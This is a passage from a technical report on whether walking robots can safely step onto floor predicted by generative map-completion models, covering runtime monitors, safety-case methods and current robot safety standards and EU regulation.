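The sensor also has to reach far enough ahead. With the braking figures from the speed example, a sensor that checks the floor 0.8 metres ahead allows a speed of 1.05 m/s. One that reaches only 0.3 metres allows about 0.48 m/s, however much free space the completion model predicts.

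Independent software can provide some of the same protection, but it can have the same blind spot. *Layered Safety* (2026) describes two collision-avoidance filters, one that plans a short time ahead and one that acts immediately. Both use a map that the software builds from recent sensor readings by removing those from the ground and flattening the rest into two dimensions. This is a sensible way to find obstacles, but the filters can't use the map to check for missing floor. Separating a filter from the completion model also doesn't give the filter a performance level.

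A wheeled robot can usually stop by cutting power to its motors and applying a brake, but a walking robot that loses power may collapse, possibly onto someone. It needs a controlled stop, which depends on working motors, balance sensors and control software. These all become part of the safety function, so the channel is less separate from the rest of the robot than it would be in a wheeled robot.

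### Checking predictions while the robot runs

A runtime monitor can compare predictions with later measurements. In *Rethinking Learned Occupancy in Autonomous Active Mapping with Observation-Gated Filtering*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation with a robot that chose its own viewpoints to map a scene. Their filter removed a predicted point once at least two camera views had included its location and no measured surface had appeared nearby. The filter restored the point if a later view found a surface there.

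The researchers tested the filter on two starting positions, chosen because the original system was prone to failure there. The share of surfaces mapped rose from 31% to 47% in one and from 84% to 96% in the other. Because of how the positions were chosen, the results don't show how much the filter would help in general.

The filter counts a view even if another object blocks the line of sight or the camera returns nothing. Zhang and colleagues recommend ignoring missing returns and counting a reading as evidence of free space only when the ray passes through the predicted point and ends beyond it. They also note that removing a predicted obstacle from the collision check can open a new route, so it needs stronger evidence than removing the same point from a list of places to explore. For the walking robot, removing predicted floor is cautious, but removing a predicted drop is risky.

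Such a check can prevent a fall only if the measurement arrives before the foot lands, and in the blind zone it may arrive too late. A late measurement can still help show that the model performs badly in a particular building. For example, if the lidar contradicts 2% of the predicted floor patches, the robot could stop using the model there.

Another kind of monitor runs the model several times and measures the spread between its outputs. *FixAnything* (2026) tried this with five runs of a generative model that repairs rendered images. The quarter of pixels with the least spread scored 25.7 decibels on a standard measure of accuracy, and the quarter with the most spread scored 14.4. The squared error was roughly 13 times as large in the high-spread quarter, so spread was a useful guide to where the model was wrong.

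Iagaru and colleagues warn that uncertainty estimates can be miscalibrated for unfamiliar inputs, so a hallucinated detail may be assigned low uncertainty. These two findings are compatible, because repeated runs can agree on the same wrong answer. A robot can safely slow down when the runs disagree widely, but it shouldn't step just because they agree. Repeated sampling also takes time or computing power. Five SceneSense predictions would take about 2.2 seconds in sequence, although a powerful enough computer could run them in parallel.

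Novelty detection checks whether the current input resembles the training data. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (Singh, Aluckal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a network that predicts where a legged robot's feet will land. The uncertainty estimate depends on both the terrain and the commanded motion, and the planner penalizes unfamiliar combinations. This reduced errors in judging which terrain the robot could cross by up to 37% in simulation. Novelty detection could help a completion model on a building site that looks nothing like its training data, but it would not help beside a stairwell that has no effect on the sensor readings.

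### Training the model to prefer one kind of error

Developers can also make some errors more costly during training. Wirges and colleagues did this to discourage their networks from predicting free space where there was an obstacle. If o and f are the correct scores for "occupied" and "free", and o′ and f′ are the predicted ones, the loss for each cell is

loss = |o′ − o| + |f′ − f| + k·(f′ − f)

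In the paper, the last term has the opposite sign, which would encourage false predictions of free space, but the paper's results fit the version given here. With k set to 0.8, the penalty is 0.18 for overstating the "free" score by 0.1 and 0.02 for understating it by the same amount.

With the extra term, the measure of false free space was 92% lower than for a similar network trained without it, but the average error was 31% higher. Another type of network achieved most of the same reduction without the extra term or a higher average error, although it took about twice as long to run. Developers should therefore compare using an asymmetric loss with using a better network.

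Such a loss changes which mistakes the model tends to make, but it adds no information about the scene. Suppose that missing a hole is penalized r times as heavily as predicting one that isn't there. Then "hole" is the best single answer only if the odds of a hole are better than 1 to r. Where floor is 999 times as likely as a stairwell, r would have to exceed 999. The model would then draw a hole in every corridor that gives those readings, and the robot would not cross any of them.

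The loss also has to match how the robot uses the map. Katyal and colleagues gave occupied cells five times the weight in training, which made obstacles in the predicted map more distinct. That suits a car, but it would encourage a walking robot's model to predict more floor. A developer of a walking robot should instead penalise floor predicted over a drop. Weighting also distorts the model's probabilities. With a fivefold weight, a perfectly trained model would output about 56% for a cell with a 20% chance of being occupied, so the planner could no longer use the output directly as the probability of occupancy.

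### When stopping is dangerous

There is a reasonable case for using completed data to permit some motion. Achey and colleagues have search and rescue in mind, where delay can be fatal. They report that robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration competition, paused for long periods to replan when new sensor data arrived. The gain may be smaller in ordinary buildings. Sharma, Chen and Tokekar (2022) found in *ProxMaP* that predicting nearby hidden space made indoor navigation 12.4% more efficient in simulation.

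The benefit also varies by situation. In *Diagnosing and Dynamically Filtering Occupancy World Models for Active Mapping*, Zhang, Liang and Zhang (2026) tested the mapping robot from 25 starting positions and found that removing completion barely changed the average share of surfaces mapped. However, removing it raised that share by 10 percentage points in the five cases where the original system had done worst, and lowered it by 5 points in the 16 where the system had done best. They conclude that a robot should neither always trust completion nor discard it entirely.

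*Perceptive Mixed-Integer Footstep Control* provides the most direct evidence that refusing to step can be dangerous. Its two-legged robot, Cassie, had a single depth camera that did not cover all the ground nearby. When the software classified unmeasured ground as unsafe, the robot fell as its operator drove it towards that ground. The developers fixed this by extending the surrounding terrain smoothly into the gaps. They concluded that treating doubtful ground as suitable for stepping is often safer for a robot with Cassie's limited ability to balance. They added that the ideal solution would include more depth sensors.

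Cassie's falls show that a planner can apply the permitted-motion rule too late. A robot that can't stand still needs somewhere to put its next foot, so the software has to reject a command while the robot can still turn or step in place on measured ground. Similarly, *FASTER* (2020) describes a drone planner that plans through unknown space but always keeps a safe fallback path available.

Even with this precaution, someone could push the robot towards ground it has not measured. If no measured foothold is within reach, stepping on predicted floor is probably better than falling. A developer could allow such steps as a last resort, as long as the planner never chooses a route that depends on them and the robot records each one.

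Achey and colleagues object to the cost of extra sensors, but that cost also has to be weighed against the cost of showing that the predictions are reliable enough in the buildings where the robot will work.

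## What would a safety case for a generative perception component have to argue?

Whether the developer of the four-legged robot adds floor sensors or relies on the predictions, the developer has to set out the reasoning in a safety case so that somebody else can check it. The safety case has to connect a claim such as "the robot is acceptably safe in this building" to surveys, test reports and design documents, in steps small enough that a reader can find a faulty one.

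### Drawing the argument

Many engineers draw a safety case as a diagram. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) among the most widely used notations. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation for safety engineers, now maintains it. Version 3, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), has six main elements:

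| Element | What it contains | Example for the blind-zone robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The robot does not step where there is no floor |
| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue separately about measured and predicted floor |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Report on trials beside 60 hidden drops |
| Context | The scope of the claim | Ground floor of one named office building |
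| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | Staff report every lifted floor panel |
| Justification | Why the author considers a claim or step acceptable | The map contains no other kind of floor |

Arrows link each claim to its support and its context. No chain of support may lead back to its starting point, so a developer can't argue both that the map is reliable because the robot has never fallen and that the robot won't fall because the map is reliable.

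An assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath that claim. If "staff report every lifted floor panel" is assumed near the top, much of the case depends on a statement with no supporting evidence. SCSC stresses that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

### What the main guides require

UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, has the broadest scope. *Intent and key principles* describes the standard as covering autonomous products that move, including mining machines and light drones, along with the machine learning and sensing they need. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a claim-based safety case and gave long lists of prompts, or points for the author to consider. UL wrote the prompts for light road vehicles but expected many to suit other systems.

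The current third edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL's public descriptions mention machine learning in general but not generative models, so a robot developer would probably have to write the prompts about predicted floor.

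AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, deals with one learned component at a time. Version 1 was published as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The developer works through six stages: defining the component's role, writing its requirements, assembling data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a pattern in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) with blanks to fill in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case built with AMLAS, reports a total of 34 pieces of safety evidence.

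*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of AMLAS, mainly covers traditional components such as image classifiers rather than generative AI. It focuses on supervised learning, in which every training example has a correct answer. LingBot-Depth fits that description fairly well, but SceneSense fits it less well because it samples, so the developer has to decide which of its possible outputs must meet a requirement. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error, which suggests that it could also be adapted to generative completion.

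ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the newest of the three and is still in its first edition. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI elements of a vehicle. It sets out principles for an assurance argument that each project writes for itself, and an annex gives an example structure. ISO explains that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk.

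It covers machine learning in general, not particular methods, and none of its clause titles mentions generative models or completed data, but a completion model in a car would be within its scope. Hodge and colleagues point out that it specifies what developers must achieve but not how to verify it. Nolte and colleagues add that it assumes someone has already written the requirements for the whole vehicle, and gives no method for tracing them down to the model.

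### From missed stop signs to a score

An argument can lose its connection to safety in that tracing. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a camera-based traffic sign detector, and Paterson and colleagues use nearly the same example. The analysis starts with how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine that limit with the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of frames the car needs before it reacts to derive requirements for the detector. It must detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position.

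The next step replaces these requirements with a single score, mean average precision, which has to reach 0.90. The score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are false, and how well its boxes overlap the correct ones. Hawkins requires a justification for the threshold, and both accounts propose showing that a box too inaccurate for the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. But a safety argument needs to show the reverse, that a detector which places signs more than 1.2 metres out will score below 0.90. Otherwise the detector could pass with signs in the wrong place.

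If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could also meet the 95% figure while missing every frame of one sign in twenty, so that the car never reacts to that sign. The earlier requirement that 99.9% of unmeasured floor patches be correct had the same weakness.

### The developer has defined the use and its domain

Suppose the top claim for the blind-zone robot is that it can walk unattended on the ground floor of one office building without unreasonable risk to people. An assessor first needs a description of the robot and the building, including a survey of stairs, shafts and removable panels.

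The description has to cover what the planner does with the model's output. "Completes the occupancy map" is accurate but omits the dangerous part, that the planner lets the robot step onto predicted floor. Paterson and colleagues recommend that safety engineers and machine-learning developers work out this context together, to avoid assumptions that would invalidate the safety case.

The weakest part of the claim is the assumption that the building still matches the survey. An assessor could ask who updates the survey when a worker lifts a panel, and what the robot does until the update is made.

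### The requirements cover completed regions

Suppose the hazard analysis allows one step into a drop per 100,000 start-ups, and one start-up in 500 has a hidden drop on the robot's route. If the robot steps wherever the map shows floor, the map may miss at most one in 200 of these drops. Experts can review this derivation. Paterson and colleagues also describe simulating a system that meets the requirements. Here, that would mean giving the robot a map that misses exactly one in 200 drops and counting the falls.

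The result depends heavily on the figure of one in 500, which could double if someone moved the charging station closer to the stairs. More seriously, there may be no useful model that can meet the accuracy requirement. If more than one hidden drop in 200 has no effect on the readings, no useful model can meet it, however it is trained.

### The data cover the drops

AMLAS calls for data that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For the robot, relevant data come from the same lidar, mounted at the same height, in similar buildings. Relevance is easy to overestimate. The detector in Hawkins's example is meant for British roads, but its roughly 52,000 images come from Germany. The developers remove the signs that Britain doesn't use, but the data are still missing British signs that Germany doesn't have.

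Completeness is hard even for traffic signs. Hawkins lists six features, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each. That makes 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 kinds of sign, which is more than there are images. Some of these combinations can't occur. A developer who wanted to cover every shape of drop at every position in the blind zone would face the same problem.

Balancing the training data causes a problem specific to models that rely on a prior. A sign classifier benefits from seeing rare signs as often as common ones. But if a developer trains a completion model on equal numbers of corridors and stairwells that give the same readings, the model learns that a stairwell is as likely as a floor, and it will draw a hole in ordinary corridors about half the time. If the developer restores the true proportions, the model will nearly always draw floor over the stairwell.

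An assessor should also ask how the developer obtained the maps. A robot usually collects them by walking where there is floor, so open shafts are probably scarce. Hawkins uses generative AI to fill gaps in the sign data by adding glare and rain, and checks a random sample of the results. If the robot's developer generated test maps this way, the generator's prior would determine which kinds of drop the robot met in testing.

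### The model meets the requirements

Under AMLAS, verification has to be independent of development, and the test data should concentrate on realistic cases likely to cause errors. For the robot, that means testing on staged drops the developers have never seen. By the rule of three, the robot would have to detect about 600 different drops without a miss to support a claimed miss rate of at most one in 200.

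The requirement also has to specify which output it applies to. A single SceneSense sample and the merged map can have different miss rates, and the planner uses the merged map.

Hawkins uses DeepCert, a method that combines mathematical proof with testing, to show that the sign detector keeps its required score up to a haze level of 0.5. This supports the safety claim only if someone also shows that any fog the car meets will be thinner than that.

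A proof of robustness can be misleading for a completion model. It typically shows that a small change in the input cannot change the output much. If the readings from a corridor and a stairwell barely differ, a robust model therefore produces nearly the same floor for both, which is the failure the assessor is worried about.

Even 600 clean trials would leave one strong objection, that the staged drops may have left more evidence in the readings than real drops do, perhaps because the testers put barriers around the staged ones.

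### The rest of the robot tolerates the remaining errors

The evidence for this claim could be trials in which testers insert false floor over real drops and check that the robot stops. SCSC's guidance on autonomous systems includes a related objective, "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." Like novelty detection, meeting this objective would not help with the hidden stairwell. The developer needs a further objective, that the robot tolerates wrong output even when the input looks normal.

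The claim depends on the protective sensor and the model not failing in the same places. If the stopping logic reads the merged map, one false patch of floor makes both fail. A separate sensor aimed at the floor avoids this, but an assessor could point out that a sheet of cardboard over an open hatch gives a normal distance reading. The safety case still has to argue that the surface the sensor detects will bear the robot's weight.

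### Monitoring continues, and updates reopen the case

AMLAS requires developers to record their assumptions about the hardware and the surroundings, and to watch for violations once the system is in use. Some problems appear only then. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the tissue. The design-stage analysis had missed this hazard, and deployment revealed it.

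An update may invalidate only part of the safety case. Retraining the robot's model means re-examining the claims about the data and the model's performance, but the survey of the building may still be valid. Moving an unchanged model to smaller hardware can also affect the case, because the software may store the model's weights less precisely. When that happens, Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification on the new hardware.

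The monitor may have little evidence of the model's errors, because on most days the robot's logs will only contain correct predictions of sound floor. Without a second sensor, the robot may not record a hidden drop on its route until it falls.

### Accurate enough, or safe when wrong

The developer can build the case around the model's accuracy or around the robot's ability to tolerate its errors. The difference is easiest to see in the probability of stepping into a drop at one start-up:

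P(step into drop) = P(drop on route) × P(map misses it | drop) × P(robot steps | missed drop)

An argument from accuracy has to show that the middle term is small, which in the example above means at most one in 200.

An argument from tolerance has to show that the last term is small. Suppose a separate floor sensor fails to stop the robot at one in 1,000 of the drops the map misses. Even if the map missed every drop, the robot would then step into one only once in 500,000 start-ups. This claim doesn't depend on the model's miss rate, so the developer can retrain the model without repeating hundreds of staged drops, as long as the update doesn't change the protection.

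| | The completion is accurate enough | The robot stays safe when the completion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must prove | The map rarely misses a drop in the buildings where the robot works | Completed data can never permit a step, and the protection rarely fails |
| Hardest evidence to obtain | A fair sample of hidden drops | Proof that measured floor is really floor, and that the robot can always stop in time |
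| After retraining | Repeat most of the argument about the model | Check that the protection is unchanged |
| In a new building | Repeat the survey and the sampling | Check that the sensor works on the new floors and drops |

The second argument relies less on the model because it has to hold whatever the model outputs. The developer still has to show that the sensor, the stopping logic and the controlled stop work, but engineers have established methods for that, and a distance sensor's response depends much less on a building's layout than a model's output does.

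The SceneSense robot as Achey and colleagues built it can't use this argument, because its first step is onto predicted floor. More generally, the argument is unavailable when the robot has to act before a sensor can check the prediction, either because it travels too fast to stop within measured space or because, like the two-legged Cassie, it needs somewhere to put its next foot. It is also unavailable when no onboard sensor can measure the missing quantity, such as the colour of a traffic light in an image generated from lidar, or when stopping is as dangerous as continuing.

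A developer in that position can still make the safety case depend less on accuracy. If the robot relies on predicted floor only for its first few steps from a charging station where someone has inspected the floor, the accuracy claim covers a few square metres instead of a whole building.

### Published safety cases

Developers of learned perception have published several safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* concerns a component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking. Paterson and colleagues also cite a full AMLAS case for a wildfire alert system, organised around two hazards: missing a real fire and reporting a false one. The robot's case could be organised in the same way, around missed drops and needless refusals.

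*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) presents an argument for an object detector in automated valet parking and computes confidence values for its claims, linked to evidence about the model and its operating conditions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) comes closer to generative AI, covering SimLingo, a model that drives a simulated car using camera images and verbal instructions. The safety case has one reusable pattern for accepting adequate instructions and another for rejecting unsuitable ones. One of its goals is that SimLingo processes the camera's information properly.

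In all of these cases, the model interprets something that a sensor recorded. The pedestrian is in the image, so a tester can label the image and count the model's misses. The robot's developer can reuse the structure of these arguments, but has to add claims about places where the sensor recorded nothing.

### Confirmation bias and false confidence

The best-known criticism of safety cases is that their writers try to prove a system safe and therefore tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, made this argument in 2011 and recommended that analysts try to show the system is unsafe. The usual example is the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after some 30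 years of flying. A robot developer whose test fleet has never fallen could easily make the same assumption.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them closer to the people who use the equipment, and calling them "risk cases". SCSC responded by changing the notation so that, since version 3, a reviewer can add a counter-argument to a GSN diagram or attach evidence that undermines a claim. For the robot, this evidence might be a log showing that 40 of the 60 supposedly different drops were at the same staircase.

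This makes doubts visible, but SCSC leaves experts to judge how far a defeated claim weakens the claims above it, and those experts may be the people who wrote the case. SCSC's own insulin pump example shows how lenient that judgement can be. In it, SCSC accepts the risk that patients alter the pump partly because nobody has reported tampering, which may only mean that nobody looked. SCSC also relies on the pump's internal checks, which are better evidence.

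Confidence values can look more precise than they are. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the robot's six supporting claims and treats them as independent, the confidence that all six hold is only about 74%. But the claims aren't independent, because several rely on the same survey of the building. Such a calculation helps find the weak claims, but it can't account for a hazard that nobody included.

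Supporters reply that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge. SCSC expects this to improve the debate between developers and assessors, and Paterson and colleagues consider it especially valuable for technology with no established safety practice. They are more modest about the evidence for AMLAS itself, saying that published studies show developers can apply it in several industries but that they are still evaluating how well it works. Being able to complete a safety case does not show that the process would have stopped a dangerous robot.

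A practical test of the robot's safety case would be to hire an independent team to find a stairwell that the map shows as floor. If the case depends on the map being accurate, one such stairwell is serious evidence against it. If the case depends on the robot tolerating map errors, the team would also have to get the robot to step over the edge to produce comparable evidence.

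## What do certifiers and regulators require today, and where are the gaps?

Besides making a good safety case, a manufacturer must obey the law wherever it sells a robot, usually by following technical standards, some for whole robots and others for their controls and sensors. As of December 2026, many of these laws and standards are relevant to the four-legged robot, but none of the main ones specifies what evidence would justify letting it step onto floor that a generative model has predicted.

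### Standards for whole robots

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the installation around it. The developer identifies the safety functions, such as stopping when someone opens a gate, and each must reach a stated performance level. A sensor that slows a robot arm as a person approaches is part of a safety function, but the depth images that show the arm where to grasp a cup normally are not. A factory could therefore use LingBot-Depth for grasping without showing that it reaches any performance level, provided that separate safety functions protect people from whatever the arm does.

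ISO 13482, from 2014, comes closer to covering the blind-zone robot. It applies to personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that carry people, and ISO has been working on a broader version for service robots. It addresses hazards such as wrong autonomous decisions and navigation errors, and treats sensing the travel surface as a safety matter, along with sensing obstacles. A manufacturer would therefore have to consider a false patch of floor, but the standard includes no test for a map that a model has partly filled in.

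Neither standard deals specifically with machines that may collapse when they lose power. ISO is drafting one that does, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance on legs or wheels. Manufacturers can't claim conformity to it until it is published, so makers of walking robots have to combine the general machinery standard with the relevant parts of the others.

A robot with a learned perception component can meet any of these standards. Certification becomes difficult when that component is part of a safety function, because the more detailed standards for controls and sensors then apply.

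### Standards for safety controls and sensors

Under ISO 13849, a control system's performance level (PL) depends on how its channels are arranged, how long its components last on average before a dangerous failure, what share of those failures its diagnostics detect, and how well it resists a single cause that disables both channels. Suppose a developer runs SceneSense on two computers that check each other, each averaging 40 years before a dangerous failure. If the diagnostics catch 90% of such failures and the power supplies are separate, the hardware could reach PL d. But both computers could still show floor where there is a stairwell, and that error would not change any of these figures.

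ISO 13849 also requires disciplined software development, with a specification that engineers can trace through the design to the tests. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that neither ISO 13849 nor the related IEC 62061 suits non-deterministic logic, because both call for behaviour that is defined, traceable and repeatable. Repeatability is the easiest of these to achieve. LingBot-Depth already gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, and SceneSense would do so with a fixed seed. Defining the behaviour is much harder, because the specification would have to state the correct output for a place that no sensor has measured.

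IEC 61496 covers devices that detect people without touching them, such as light curtains and laser scanners, and relies heavily on physical tests. For a laser scanner, testers place objects of a specified size and reflectance, including very dark ones, in the protected area, and the scanner must detect them within its stated response time. A neural network that interprets measured returns could in principle pass such a test, but a completion model could not pass it for an object the sensor cannot reach.

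IEC TS 62998 leaves more room for new technology. It covers safety-related sensors, and combinations of sensors, that don't fit the established product standards. It also lets a sensor system output a confidence value with a detection, but the developer must show that the value is justified in the conditions of use. This is not enough for floor that the sensors haven't measured, because a model can be well calibrated overall and still assign high confidence to wrong predictions beside every stairwell.

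### What certificates cover in practice

Certified perception products do a much narrower job than a robot's mapping software. These are typical examples:

| Product | Certified function | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Safety laser scanner, such as SICK's microScan3 | Signals a stop when something enters a set area | PL d, SIL 2 |
| Safety radar, such as Inxpect's | Signals a stop when it detects a person's movement in a set area | PL d, SIL 2 |
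| 3D time-of-flight camera, such as SICK's safeVisionary2 | Signals a stop when something enters a set volume | PL c |

PL c allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours, and PL d allows up to one. In each case, the level applies to the detection function and its safety output. Many of these devices also send distance readings to navigation software. The level generally doesn't cover those readings, though a robot builder might assume it does, and it certainly doesn't cover a map that a model completes from them.

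These products also treat missing data as a possible hazard, whereas a completion model fills it in. A safety laser scanner with a badly soiled window switches off its output, which stops the machine. Veo Robotics' FreeMove, which TÜV Rheinland certified for PL d, monitored a robot arm with several 3D cameras and treated any space that none of them could see as if a person might be in it.

No public certificate appears to cover a safety function that relies on generatively completed data. There may have been little demand for one. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), a representative of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC said that AI-based safety systems did not appear to be used in many machines. The representative also knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI.

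### Guidance on AI in safety functions

In January 2024, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, 2024).

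The blind-zone robot could fall under either of the first two. If the robot relies on the completed map to determine whether a step is safe, the model is part of the safety function. If a separate floor sensor can stop the robot, a conventional safety function protects people from the model's mistakes.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but developers can find other methods that achieve the necessary properties. No such methods are known for Class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might belong in Class I. A model that has to tell a floor from a stairwell when both give the same sensor readings seems to belong in Class III, because no development method could supply the missing information.

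Nemko Digital, part of a testing and certification group, stresses that the document is guidance and contains no mandatory requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to supply them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for the same three uses of AI, and developers will apply it alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will give examples. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, from the Serbian standards institute ISS, lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

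BSI, the British standards body, says the series applies to all types of AI technology unless otherwise specified and covers machine learning in particular detail. A completion model would therefore be in scope, but that alone doesn't tell a developer how to specify or test the model's output in unmeasured places.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will soon be the most important law for a robot sold in Europe. It will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing the Machinery Directive, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It would cover a commercial version of the four-legged robot, but it exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories.

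The Regulation's general requirements already cover the false floor. Control systems must prevent hazardous situations, and errors in their logic must not lead to them, whether or not the machine uses AI. Where the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the Regulation requires the design to come as close as possible. A manufacturer would struggle to use this exception to defend relying on predicted floor, since a sensor aimed at the floor already exists.

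For most machines, the manufacturer assesses conformity itself. Six categories always need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has put forward for such assessments. The European Parliament lists them, and two concern machine learning:

- safety components that ensure safety functions and whose behaviour is fully or partially "self-evolving" through machine learning
- machines with built-in systems of that kind that the supplier has not sold separately, in which case the notified body assesses only those systems

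Devices that detect people, such as laser scanners, are on a second list. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) explain that their manufacturers can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they also need a notified body.

Both machine-learning categories apply only to systems that ensure a safety function, which the Regulation defines as one that carries out a protective measure. The robot's manufacturer could argue that SceneSense only helps plan routes and doesn't ensure a safety function. An assessor could reply that the planner's refusal to step where the map shows no ground is a protective measure, and that SceneSense changes the map. The assessor's description fits this robot better, because the planner would no longer refuse to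 step where SceneSense had added false floor.

### Does a frozen model count?

The same two categories also depend on the phrase "self-evolving behaviour", which the Regulation does not define. The phrase could cover only models that keep learning while the machine is in use, or it could also cover frozen models such as SceneSense, whose weights stay fixed after training. If it covers frozen models, many more manufacturers will need a notified body.

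In another article, Intertek (2025) argues that networks that learned before the sale do count. It reads the rule as concerning a system's capabilities, and says these networks are still less predictable than conventional software. It expressly includes frozen reinforcement learning and systems adapted from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many uses.

TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that fully trained systems fall outside the rules on self-evolving behaviour, even though they are especially common in practice. Both organisations have an interest in the answer. Intertek sells assessments that the broad reading would make compulsory. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of certification companies, was arguing that machinery should stay under the EU's general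 AI law, and gaps in the Machinery Regulation supported its case.

The Regulation's introductory text is only partly helpful. Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machine builders' association VDMA, quotes a passage that exempts software that can't learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen model can't learn in operation, but nobody programmed its individual responses. Gorenflos López notes that many gradations are possible between the two extremes and suggests that official guidance might settle the matter.

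The safety requirements seem to favour the narrow reading. Manufacturers must consider hazards that might arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and must prevent dangerous changes to its settings during a learning phase. Neither requirement applies much to a model that can't change. Intertek gives a good reason why lawmakers might want to cover frozen models, since SceneSense can draw false floor without learning anything new, but that is a weaker argument about what the current text means.

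The official guide to the Regulation has not yet resolved the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The official guide will not be legally binding, so a court could disagree with it.

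The classification affects both who carries out the assessment and which requirements apply. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. Its software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A manufacturer that takes the narrow reading may leave out all of these measures.

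### How the AI Act applies to machinery

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would originally have applied its requirements for high-risk AI directly to machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply directly. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

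The new requirements must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the machine, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

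The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for about 18 months before the AI requirements must apply. TÜV AI.Lab had warned of a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years if a group of product laws were moved out of the AI Act. That forecast no longer applies because the final law moved only machinery and set a deadline, but 18 months is still long enough for a company to launch a robot.

During the gap, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act as evidence that they meet any corresponding machinery requirements. IBF Solutions reports that the first of these, EN 18286:2026, gained official recognition on 14 October 2026. It covers the provider's quality management system but does not set a limit on how often a model may show floor where there is none.

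The new requirements will apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and if the product also has to undergo third-party assessment. The dispute about frozen models therefore matters here too, because the requirements may not apply to a frozen model that doesn't trigger third-party assessment.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, and the provider determines that purpose. Systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation don't qualify. A robot maker that presents SceneSense as a faster way to explore buildings could use this exclusion to argue that it isn't a safety component.

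The second half of the definition covers any component whose failure or malfunctioning endangers people. This could include the model whatever its stated purpose, but if the model draws floor over a stairwell, the manufacturer could deny that it failed or malfunctioned, because it may be working exactly as its developers built it. The law's application could therefore depend on whether such an error counts as a fault or a functional insufficiency.

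### The United States and aviation

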